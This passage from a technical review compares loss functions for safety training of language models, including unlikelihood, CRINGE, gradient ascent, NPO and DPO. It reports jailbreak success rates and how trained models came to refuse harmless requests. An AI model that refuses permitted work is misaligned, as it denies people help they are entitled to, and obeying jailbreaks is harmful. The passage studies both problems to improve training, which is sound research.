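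The other variants' results make luck a serious possibility. At weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0, PT-ALIGN scored about the same overall as SFT, and slightly worse on the harmless questions. Removing the mask lowered the score by nine questions, to one below SFT. That is a surprisingly large drop, given that the mask exempts only a shared opening. Perhaps the opening matters a lot, as it does in the four-token example, but ordinary variation between training runs could have produced the same drop. Some of the totals also contain small errors. For instance, the category scores at a weight of 1.0 imply 81.9% overall, not the printed 82.81%.

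The harm score isn't affected by this rounding to whole questions, and PT-ALIGN's 0.30 is the best in the table. But that is a single score from one automatic judge, with no measure of how much it would vary if the training were repeated. The comparison with DPO deserves even less weight, because developers normally run SFT before DPO, whereas Xu and colleagues describe all these runs as based on the raw LLaMA2-13B. They also give training settings for SFT and PT-ALIGN but none for DPO.

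PT-ALIGN's most striking result is against AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak attack that rewrites harmful requests into fluent, disguised versions. The attack succeeded 29.37% of the time against the untrained model, 5.06% against Meta's safety-trained version and 0.51% against the PT-ALIGN model, or about two of the 400 test cases. But PT-ALIGN doesn't report a result for the model trained with SFT alone. That model did nearly as well on plain harmful requests and might have resisted most of these attacks too, so we can't tell from this test how much the penalty contributed.

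Xu and colleagues also applied the method to seven other models. Scores on the harmless questions rose by 4 to 29 points, with the smallest gains in models that already had safety training. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by less than one point. These runs show that roughly 130 steps of joint training can make a range of older models safer without obvious damage to their knowledge. However, these runs also lack an SFT-only comparison. The tests for side effects were all multiple-choice, so they would not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless requests in conversation.

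### CRINGE: a contrast with one alternative

The unlikelihood loss raises the scores of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, whereas CRINGE, which Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022, raises the score of only one. For each token of an unwanted reply, CRINGE samples one of the model's most probable alternatives in proportion to their probabilities. It then treats the two tokens as if they were the only choices and trains the model to prefer the alternative. The loss is log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁻ is the score of the unwanted token and s⁺ is the score of the alternative.

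The slope of this loss is p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), where p⁻ is the probability of the unwanted token and p⁺ is that of the sampled alternative. The loss pushes the unwanted token's score down and the alternative's score up by this amount. In the earlier example, if "Here" were sampled as the alternative to "Sure", the push would be 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, in each direction. Like the unlikelihood loss, CRINGE has less effect as the unwanted token becomes rare, but rarity here is relative to the sampled alternative. CRINGE mainly teaches the model to rank the unwanted token below other likely tokens.

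In the chatbot experiment described earlier, the model trained with CRINGE replied safely to 99.9% of toxic prompts, compared with 86.7% for the model trained with unlikelihood, but only the CRINGE model got a second round of training. After one round it reached 94.5%, so a fair estimate of the advantage from the loss itself is about 8 points. In ordinary conversation, the chatbot's replies overlapped equally well with human replies under both methods.

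Other ways of using the same negative data did as well as a single round of CRINGE. DIRECTOR, which adds a second output to the model to judge each candidate token, reached 95.2%. A model that scores each token separately, without a softmax, reached 94.7%. The gap between CRINGE and unlikelihood was smaller on other tasks. When models were trained to avoid contradictions, 95.3% of replies were consistent with one round of CRINGE and 92.3% with unlikelihood. The safety comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained on the safe remarks alone, so it compares penalties with one another but doesn't show what a penalty adds to SFT.

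CRINGE probably would not keep its advantage when the unwanted reply is a set of dangerous instructions. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model good enough to supply reasonable alternatives. Most of the likely alternatives to an insult are ordinary words, but when a model is about to comply with a dangerous request, the likely alternatives to "Sure" include "Here", which also begins a compliant answer. With the probabilities in the example, CRINGE would draw "Here" 62.5% of the time and "Sorry" 12.5%. Averaged over many draws, it would raise "Here" by 0.44 and "Sorry" by 0.12, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 under the unlikelihood loss. Because CRINGE would still raise a compliant opening the most, it needs a safe target too.

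Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) later adapted the loss to pairs of preferred and rejected answers by adding a margin, in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. The new version outperformed DPO on AlpacaFarm, but that benchmark tests general instruction following, not safety. They also found that repeating the training on new answers was important, and that DPO could be repeated in the same way.

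### Later uses

Safety researchers appear to have made little use of −log(1 − p) since mid-2025. The newer papers that use it, including the four from 2026 discussed above, are about reasoning or formal languages. They treat the loss as a known tool and focus on where to apply it.

Penalties similar to unlikelihood training can make models refuse harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) compares an unlikelihood-style penalty with IPO, a relative of DPO, in training where an attack alters the numerical form of each request to provoke harmful answers. Of 5,700 harmless MMLU questions, the small model Phi-3-mini refused none before this training, 20 after training with the penalty and 2 after training with IPO. Zephyr-7B went from no refusals to 217 with the penalty, or nearly 4%. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, refused 5 questions after training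 with the penalty and none after IPO, but the penalty also gave it better protection. Politely worded harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time after training with the penalty and 10% after IPO, compared with 5% before either. The extra refusals may therefore result from training more strongly against harmful answers in general, not from a fault in this particular loss.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead identifies the toxic tokens in a training text, then applies the ordinary SFT loss to the remaining tokens and the same loss with its sign reversed to the toxic ones. This avoids much of the penalty on innocent words, but the penalty on each toxic token becomes log p instead of −log(1 − p). The push on the token's score is then 1 − p, which grows as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.01, the reversed loss pushes the score down by 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the unlikelihood loss.

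## Preventing collapse when harmful answers are pushed down

*IF-GUIDE* reverses the loss on toxic tokens, which is a form of gradient ascent. Developers can also apply gradient ascent to a whole harmful answer. It is the simplest direct penalty, but using it alone for more than a few steps usually ruins the model. The methods that replaced it weaken the penalty as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and most also train the model on something to write instead.

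### Why gradient ascent does not stop

With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient ascent lowers the score of an unwanted token with probability p by 1 − p, as in *IF-GUIDE*, and raises every other token's score by that token's own probability. The downward push is 0.40 when p is 0.60 and almost exactly 1 when p is one in a million, so it grows as the token becomes rarer, while the push of the unlikelihood loss fades. The loss being minimised, log p, also has no lower limit, so another step can always reduce it, however rare the token becomes.

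All of a model's scores depend on the same parameters, so a full-sized step against an answer the model would never give still changes how it writes everything else. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted text but doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned from it, because it takes a new path rather than reversing the original training.

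In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. They used the TOFU benchmark, which has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all 200, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Under gradient ascent alone, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish, a failure they called catastrophic collapse.

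Forgetting also got worse after a brief improvement, because TOFU compares the model with one that was never trained on the authors, which still writes fluently, unlike a collapsed one. In the 1% task, forgetting peaked at the sixth gradient step. It is hard to stop training at the peak because its position varied between tasks without a clear pattern.

### Red-Instruct

Bhardwaj and Poria had run into the same problem a year earlier, when they penalised the harmful conversations in HarmfulQA, a dataset they extracted from ChatGPT. They used their method, Red-Instruct, to train two versions of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They trained the first on 7,356 safe conversations, about 13,400 helpful answers from ChatGPT and 20,790 ordinary conversations of the kind originally used to train Vicuna. They trained the second for 200 steps on paired safe and harmful conversations, with gradient ascent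 on the harmful replies, before giving it the same training as the first.

The original plan was to use the harmful data throughout training, but the model stopped producing text under continuous gradient ascent. Giving the penalty a larger weight had the same effect. Running the penalty for more than 200 steps caused a large drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Even the 200 steps that were kept lowered scores by more than 1.5 points on MMLU and 0.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, whereas training on safe data steadily raised the TruthfulQA score by about 2 points.

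To prevent collapse, Bhardwaj and Poria added a threshold. The loss function printed in their paper gives a harmful reply a weight of −0.1 when its loss is 1.0 or less, so training makes the reply less likely. Above 1.0, the weight becomes +1, the same as for a safe reply, and training makes the harmful reply more likely. These weights therefore pull the model back towards the harmful reply ten times as strongly as they push it away.

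The effect on the model depends on whether the software averages the loss over tokens, as is usual, or sums it, as the paper's formula for log p suggests. With averaging, a loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The two terms would then hold harmful replies near that level, which is a perplexity of only 2.7. Summing would be worse, because a 100-token reply would stay below 1.0 only if its tokens had a typical probability above 0.99, so the first 200 steps would mostly have been SFT on harmful replies. Both readings are inferences from the printed formula, and averaging seems more likely.

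The table compares the two versions with the original Vicuna and with a control trained further on ordinary conversations only. The first four rows give attack success rates on 200 harmful questions, so lower is better. The last three rows give scores on the HHH test, where higher is better.

| | Original | Ordinary conversations only | With safe data | With safe and harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
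| Plain questions | 2.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 53.2% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 57.0% |
| The study's own jailbreak | 87.5% | 86.0% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| A variant of that jailbreak | 91.5% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| HHH: harmless | 68.9% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 81.0% |
| HHH: helpful | 55.9% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| HHH: honest | 59.0% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 54.1% |

Adding harmful data made the model easier to attack in all four tests. The success rate of the study's own jailbreak rose from 76.5% to 85.5%, a difference of 18 questions that is probably too large to be chance. The model trained with harmful data did worse than the original Vicuna on plain questions and on step-by-step prompts. However, its score on the harmless questions of the HHH test rose from 70.7% to 81.0%.

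Those two results can both be right, because choosing the better of two finished answers is a different task from writing a safe answer under attack. The HHH result is also weaker than it looks, since the gain amounts to six of 58 harmless questions. Bhardwaj and Poria blame the poor resistance to attack on unstable training, which they think added noise to the model. The threshold may also have contributed by training the model back towards harmful replies. The extra steps used twice the learning rate of the main training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful data. It shows that this form of gradient ascent did more harm than good under attack, but provides little evidence about penalties that fade smoothly.

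### The weight in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the penalty such a fade. For each answer, let R be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. R is 0 at the start, positive once the answer has become more likely and negative once it has become rarer. With R_s for the safe answer and R_h for the harmful one, the DPO loss is

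−log σ(β(R_s − R_h)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β determines how far the model can move before the loss loses interest in the pair, and its default value is 0.1.

Differentiating the loss gives an SFT step on the safe answer and a gradient ascent step on the harmful one, both multiplied by β and by the weight σ(β(R_h − R_s)). This weight starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 as R_h − R_s increases, and falls towards 0 as it decreases. Because the weight depends only on this difference, it also falls when both answers become less likely, as long as R_h falls more than R_s.

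Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline without the weight, which raised the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one at full strength throughout. The resulting model repeated a single word over and over when asked to summarise forum posts, and they left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

The name of this baseline, "unlikelihood", has caused some confusion. The baseline minimises log p for the rejected answer, so it is gradient ascent combined with SFT. Its failure is not evidence against the different unlikelihood loss used in PT-ALIGN.

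### NPO

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO. Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived it by treating each unwanted answer as the loser of a pair with no winner, which leaves the loss

−(2/β) log σ(−βR_h).

The gradient of NPO is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2σ(βR_h). The weight is exactly 1 at the start, so the first step of NPO is identical to a step of gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.54 once the answer is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely than under the reference model, and to 0.013 once it is e⁵⁰ times less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 for longer, and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

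The important difference between NPO and gradient ascent is how fast the model moves away from the original. For a simple classifier, and under some assumptions about the data, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that this distance grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the lower bound on its loss. The bound can't be the whole explanation, because the loss reaches its minimum of zero only when the unwanted answer has a probability of zero, so a further step can always reduce it, as with gradient ascent.

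Suppose a model has only two possible tokens, the unwanted one starts at a probability of 0.60, and training changes the scores directly with a learning rate of 1. The table gives the unwanted token's approximate probability under three penalties.

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁸⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.005 |
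| 1,000 | 10⁻⁸⁶⁷ | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.0005 |

Increasing training from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the exponent by ten under gradient ascent but adds ten to it under NPO. The unlikelihood loss is by far the gentlest of the three. For a single token, NPO with the usual β keeps lowering the probability long after it is effectively zero.

NPO's penalty fades much sooner on longer answers, because R_h adds up the changes over all the tokens. A 100-token answer becomes e¹⁰ times less likely when each token loses about 10% of its probability, and e⁵⁰ times less likely when each loses about 40%. The same β can therefore penalize a long set of instructions much less than a one-line reply.

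The weight also applies to the answer as a whole. Each token is still pushed down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, so tokens that are already unlikely are pushed down the most. DPO has the same property. *GAW-PO* (2026) addresses this by giving each token of the rejected answer its own weight in the DPO loss, since only some tokens cause the rejection.

### Repairs to NPO

The first step of negative preference optimization (NPO) is the same as a step of gradient ascent, so NPO can do damage before its weight on each answer has had time to fall. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, measured these weights on the TOFU benchmark and found that most were still close to 1 during the first pass through the data, when general ability also dropped most. NPO also scored higher for forgetting on the longer half of the answers (0.81) than on the shorter half (0.58).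 A score of 1 would mean that a statistical test could not tell the model from one that never saw the data. They argue that long answers are easier to forget and that too much of NPO's optimization goes toward them.

SimNPO, an alternative to NPO, drops the reference model and replaces R_h with the answer's average log-probability per token. It also divides the push by the answer's length. The weight then depends on how likely the answer is now, rather than how far its likelihood has fallen. On TOFU, SimNPO had a forgetting score of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, and general ability was almost the same (0.58 compared with 0.57).

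Removing the reference model also removes the measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the original and lose much of their general ability, even with a second loss meant to preserve it. Fan and colleagues' results conflict with this, so the benefit of removing the reference model probably depends on the task and the settings.

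*BLADE* (2026) has a firmer stopping rule. Its loss raises the model's uncertainty about the next token in the unwanted text until that uncertainty reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum. The gradient is then exactly zero, which never happens with NPO or the unlikelihood loss. For a chatbot, this would solve only part of the problem, because a model that is highly uncertain about every next word after a dangerous request will write nonsense instead of a refusal.

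*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) avoids reversing the loss. Its method builds on ordinary training to memorise the unwanted data, during which the loss falls steadily and cannot go below zero. Applying this method to harmful answers would mean first training a model to give them.

Researchers still disagree about how far the fading weight prevents collapse. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) groups NPO with gradient ascent among methods that lead to uncontrolled optimisation and a severe loss of ability. "Uncontrolled" seems too strong for NPO given the logarithmic growth, but a slow drift can still do damage if training is long or β is small.

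### Keeping ordinary text and refusals intact

Much of the protection credited to NPO comes from the retain loss that unlearning researchers usually add, which is SFT on text the model should still be able to write. In the TOFU experiments of Fan and colleagues, the general ability score fell from 0.62 to 0.00 with gradient ascent alone. With a retain loss, it was 0.56 after gradient ascent and 0.57 after NPO. NPO's fading weight added almost nothing to general ability there, although only NPO also convincingly removed the model's knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors.

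The weight mattered more in another of their tests, in which the model had to forget the contents of books. Its score on knowledge it should have kept started at 67.0. Gradient ascent with a retain loss reduced it to 0.1, NPO to 23.7 and SimNPO to 48.3. So a retain loss can keep gradient ascent from collapsing the model on an easy task but not on a hard one, and even the better penalties can remove knowledge the model should keep.

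The retain loss may also help with forgetting. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2, they were surprised that both general ability and forgetting improved. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again, possibly because the penalty had become too small relative to the retain loss.

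Safety training, unlike unlearning, must teach the model to reply sensibly to a harmful request as well as remove the harmful answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, therefore combined three losses in a method called Safe Unlearning: an NPO-type penalty on harmful answers, SFT on refusals of the same requests, and SFT on ordinary conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary conversations, then repeated the training with one loss left out.

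When trained without the refusal loss, Llama and Mistral both answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. Without the loss on ordinary conversations, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded by another model, fell from 6.78 to 3.23, and Mistral's fell from 5.55 to 4.13. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, dropped by only 1.1 and 0.5 points, so checking for collapse with multiple-choice questions alone would have missed most of the damage.

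Harmful answers had a perplexity of 1.8 under a Llama model trained on the ordinary conversations alone and 1.7 million under the one trained with all three losses. The average loss per token was nearly 14 higher, or about 1,400 over an answer of 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, the NPO weight would have become negligible long before the loss rose that far, so either β was much smaller or the early steps carried the model well past the point where the weight fades. In both cases, the weight limits how hard training pushes without determining where the model ends up.

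When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with DPO, a small β made jailbreaks less successful than a large β did, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With the large β, the perplexity of harmful answers was 2.7, hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 22.2% of the time, and the model refused 8.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. With the small β, perplexity reached 1.4 million, the jailbreaks succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the model refused 35.6% of the harmless requests. The trade-off was milder for Mistral, whose refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.6% to 24.4%.

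Excessive refusal can also come from the choice of preferred answer. In unlearning, researchers sometimes use DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred reply. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that the model may then give that reply to questions it should still answer. It notes that NPO avoids this problem but has no positive signal.

### D2O and the model's own answers as anchors

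For a positive signal, Duan and colleagues used the model's own answers in place of the human-preferred ones they distrusted. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O), involves the following steps for each request:

1. The model generates 11 answers of its own, with added instructions that include moral guidance. These serve as anchors.
2. The software computes R for each anchor and averages the results.
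3. It puts this average in the place of R_s in the DPO loss, with the human-rejected answer as the harmful one and β = 0.1.

The loss makes the anchors more likely as a group and the rejected answer less likely, with the same fading weight as DPO. Each anchor receives one eleventh of the upward push, so a single bad anchor does limited damage. Duan and colleagues planned to keep generating new anchors as the model improved, but this was slow, so they made most of them beforehand. Making all of them beforehand gave nearly the same result.

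The table compares D2O with the earlier DPO results for Alpaca-7B and with several other methods. It also includes a helpfulness score (higher is better). All the penalties use answers that humans rejected.

| Training | Answers made more likely | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Gradient ascent | None | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| NPO-type penalty | None | −0.91 | −13.49 |
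| SFT, no penalty | Human-preferred | −0.35 | −12.18 |
| DPO | Human-preferred | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| SFT, no penalty | Anchors | −1.44 | −13.53 |
| DPO | Anchors | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D2O | Anchors, averaged | −4.27 | −13.17 |
| D2O without instructions | Uninstructed anchors, averaged | 1.09 | −12.45 |

Gradient ascent scores worst of the full methods, at 1.21. The results look more like those of a model that barely changed than the catastrophic unlearning Duan and colleagues describe. The model's helpfulness stayed close to the original, and its MMLU score was 38.63, compared with 38.61 before training. The training was probably too weak to work, and a stronger run might have caused the collapse that other researchers saw.

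The NPO-type penalty used the same kind of data without anchors and reached −0.91, close to DPO's −1.02. Adding human-preferred answers to the penalty thus barely reduced harm any further, which supports discarding them.

D2O has the lowest harmfulness score in the table, −4.27, partly because of averaging. DPO with the same anchors and rejected answers reached only −2.97, but it kept helpfulness at the original level, while D2O lost about 1.3 points. Two people who rated replies to 200 test requests also found D2O's less harmful than those from the original Alpaca and from DPO trained on the full human-labelled dataset.

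For the last row, Duan and colleagues generated the anchors without instructions. Harmfulness was 1.09, hardly better than with no training and much worse than with the penalty alone. Many of Alpaca's uninstructed answers are harmful because it often complies with harmful requests. Making those answers more likely apparently cancelled most of the penalty's effect.

D2O therefore needs no human examples of good answers, but it does need a positive signal, which it gets from the instructions. SFT on the instructed anchors without a penalty lowered harmfulness by 2.80, and the NPO-type penalty without anchors lowered it by 2.27. If these effects were additive, combining them would give a score of about −3.7, between the results for DPO and D2O on the same anchors. Reward scores may not be additive, but the figures suggest that the safe answers contributed at least as much as the harmful ones.

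Better anchors mainly improve helpfulness. In an experiment on the small model Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues had the model correct its own answers and used GPT-4o to check their quality. Harmfulness fell only slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

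## Where the lost probability goes

A penalty lowers the probability of a harmful answer but doesn't specify which other answers should become more likely. In the four-token example, most of the lost probability went to "Here", which also begins a compliant reply. DPO can have the same problem even though it trains on a safe answer at the same time, because it can make the safe answer less likely too.

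### How a preferred answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on how much the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has changed since the start of training. Suppose a refusal's log-probability falls from −50 to −70 while the harmful answer's falls from −60 to −120. The gap has widened by 40, and with β = 0.1 the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.02. The refusal is now nearly 500 million times less likely than it was at the start, even though the lower loss makes the training look successful.

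*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is often benign, as when one refusal loses probability to another with different wording. The paper calls it catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

They looked for catastrophic displacement in the simplest possible setting, a single request with one-token answers. Each request asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They ran SFT on the preferred tokens and then DPO on one request. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different requests.

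| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

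The largest drop, in the first row, was benign because the probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes". Tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability when the preferred and rejected tokens were similar.

### Similar answers and the CHES score

A model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding. If training could change each score separately, DPO would always raise the preferred token's probability in this experiment, because the upward and downward halves of the loss cancel for every other token, so only the preferred token's score would rise and only the rejected token's score would fall. But a change to the hidden embedding changes all the scores together.

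DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose each vector has only one entry, which measures how negative the word is: 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden embedding in the negative direction, because 2 − 3 = −1. A step of size 0.5 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 1.5, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end with 0.52, 0.02 and 0.46. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 17 to 28, as DPO requires, but "Yes" has gained all the probability that the other two lost.

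Real embeddings have thousands of entries, and training also changes the token vectors, which helps the preferred token. Razin and colleagues' theory covers both effects, with the simplification that it treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable. For longer answers, it leads to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_s · H_h − H_s · H_s,

where H_s is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position in the preferred answer and H_h is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and predicts more displacement.

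To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Sets with higher scores always produced more displacement, and the sets with the lowest scores made the preferred answers more likely. Edit distance, which measures how much text must change to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so they adjusted it for length in their safety experiment.

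### When training to refuse reduces refusals

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already had some safety training, to refuse requests from the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a reward model ranked them.

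After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training did not also aim to make the models more helpful, so an ordinary trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain these drops.

The likely cause is that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. The training therefore often penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another, much like penalising "Never" in favour of "No". When Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, refusals fell in both cases. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores.

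Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusal rates and raised them above where they started. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. DPO worked without displacement on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models.

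A developer could probably get much of the benefit without computing CHES, by using the filter described earlier for noisy labels and keeping only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

### The squeezing effect

Penalising an answer the model would hardly ever give can also cause trouble. Ren and Sutherland showed that a gradient ascent step on an improbable token concentrates probability on whichever token was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. They proved that in a simple softmax classifier, the penalised option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains probability. When one option dominates, the rest generally lose probability too.

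In the earlier four-token example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.60, "Here" 0.25, "I" 0.10 and "Sorry" 0.05. If the harmful answer in the data begins with another word, with probability 0.0001, each gradient ascent step with a learning rate of 1 raises every other token's score by that token's probability. After five steps, "Sure" has risen to 0.98 and "Sorry" has fallen to 0.002. The penalised word started with almost no probability, so nearly all of the gain for "Sure" came from tokens that the training did not penalise. The unlikelihood loss would have left these probabilities almost unchanged.

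Ren and Sutherland then looked for squeezing in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, they tracked the preferred and rejected answers to 500 requests, along with paraphrases and unrelated text, and all of these eventually became less likely. To find the missing probability, they summed the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The effect was stronger when longer SFT before DPO had made the model's predictions more concentrated.

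This matters when choosing harmful answers, because text from an old model such as Alpaca may be very improbable for a current model. A DPO-type penalty on such text could reinforce the current model's existing behaviour more than it removes a real fault. If the model usually refuses, squeezing would reinforce its refusals, perhaps including unnecessary ones. Squeezing therefore doesn't easily explain the Llama result, in which the model initially refused most requests and the penalised answers were its own.

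Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to run SFT on both answers before DPO, as described earlier, so that the rejected answer is no longer improbable when the penalty starts. After four passes of DPO, the resulting replies won 69% of comparisons against replies from the usual procedure with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude.

The effect of a single training step may not predict where a whole training run will end. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured whether each half of the DPO loss had moved earlier versions of the model towards the final model's replies. On requests similar to the training data, the preferred answers caused most of the movement. On a related but different set of requests, the penalty on rejected answers at first moved the model away from the final replies and only later towards them. Training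 with NPO, which uses only penalties, moved the model steadily towards the final replies. These experiments used general helpfulness data and fictional facts, so the pattern may differ for harmful requests.

### Penalising similar meanings

If the lost probability goes to a paraphrase, the model can still give the harmful information. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that both gradient ascent and NPO initially made likely rewordings of the unwanted text more probable. Gradient ascent later damaged the model enough to weaken the effect, but under NPO the probability stayed with the paraphrases.

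Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tried to prevent this by penalising closeness in meaning. Their loss is based on the earth mover's distance, the lowest cost of moving probability around to turn one distribution into another. Moving it between tokens with similar meanings costs little. Since the exact distance is slow to compute, they use a simpler lower bound:

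1. The software scales every token's vector to length 1.
2. It averages these vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token.
3. It computes the squared distance between this average and the vector of the next token in the harmful answer.
4. Training increases that distance.

If the model moved all its probability from "Sure" to a near-synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance would be 0.2, compared with 2 for an unrelated token. The loss therefore favours a change in meaning over a change of wording. But it compares individual tokens, so it may not stop the model from moving probability from "Sure" to "Here", which has a different meaning but can begin the same harmful answer.

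Lu and colleagues compared this loss with a likelihood-only version, −log(1 − P), where P is the probability of the harmful answer. If P were the product of the token probabilities, it would be close to zero for any long answer and the loss would have almost no effect, so the software probably averages over tokens. Both versions also included SFT on about 20,000 ordinary instructions, but no safe answers to harmful requests. The table gives the number of harmful replies to 518 test requests, totaled across four test sets.

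| Harmful examples in training | Llama 7B, likelihood only | Llama 7B, semantic | Llama 13B, likelihood only | Llama 13B, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 500 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 300 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 55 | 5 | 74 | 6 |

With 100 examples the semantic loss was far better, but with 300 or more the 13-billion-parameter model did about equally well with either loss. The two losses have different scales, so part of the gap may come from how strongly each one affected training. On AlpacaEval, which compares general replies with those of a reference model, the semantic version's win rate was 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points higher on all four models tested.

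Some of the lost probability evidently went to refusals, although the training data contained none. As the models became safer under either loss, they also refused more harmless requests that contained alarming words. Lu and colleagues tried to correct this with 3,335 harmless requests of that kind, paired with ordinary answers. Neither version then made Llama 7B as safe as before, and when they increased the penalty's weight, the model began giving non-English answers. They blame the machine-written answers, but the problem grew with the penalty's weight, and foreign words are far from harmful English tokens, so the penalty probably contributed.

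### Learning from penalised text

A penalty can also teach a model the text it is supposed to avoid. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, demonstrated this with Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, and random passwords of 16 tokens drawn from an alphabet of 26.

Roger first trained the model to write random passwords, then used DPO to penalise 2,560 specific passwords whenever the word "regular" came before them. Finally, Roger trained the model to produce 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the penalties. The remaining 5% appeared only as penalised examples, but after "reverse" the model still gave their tokens a probability 13% above chance on average. The result held across eight runs, with a p-value below 0.0003.

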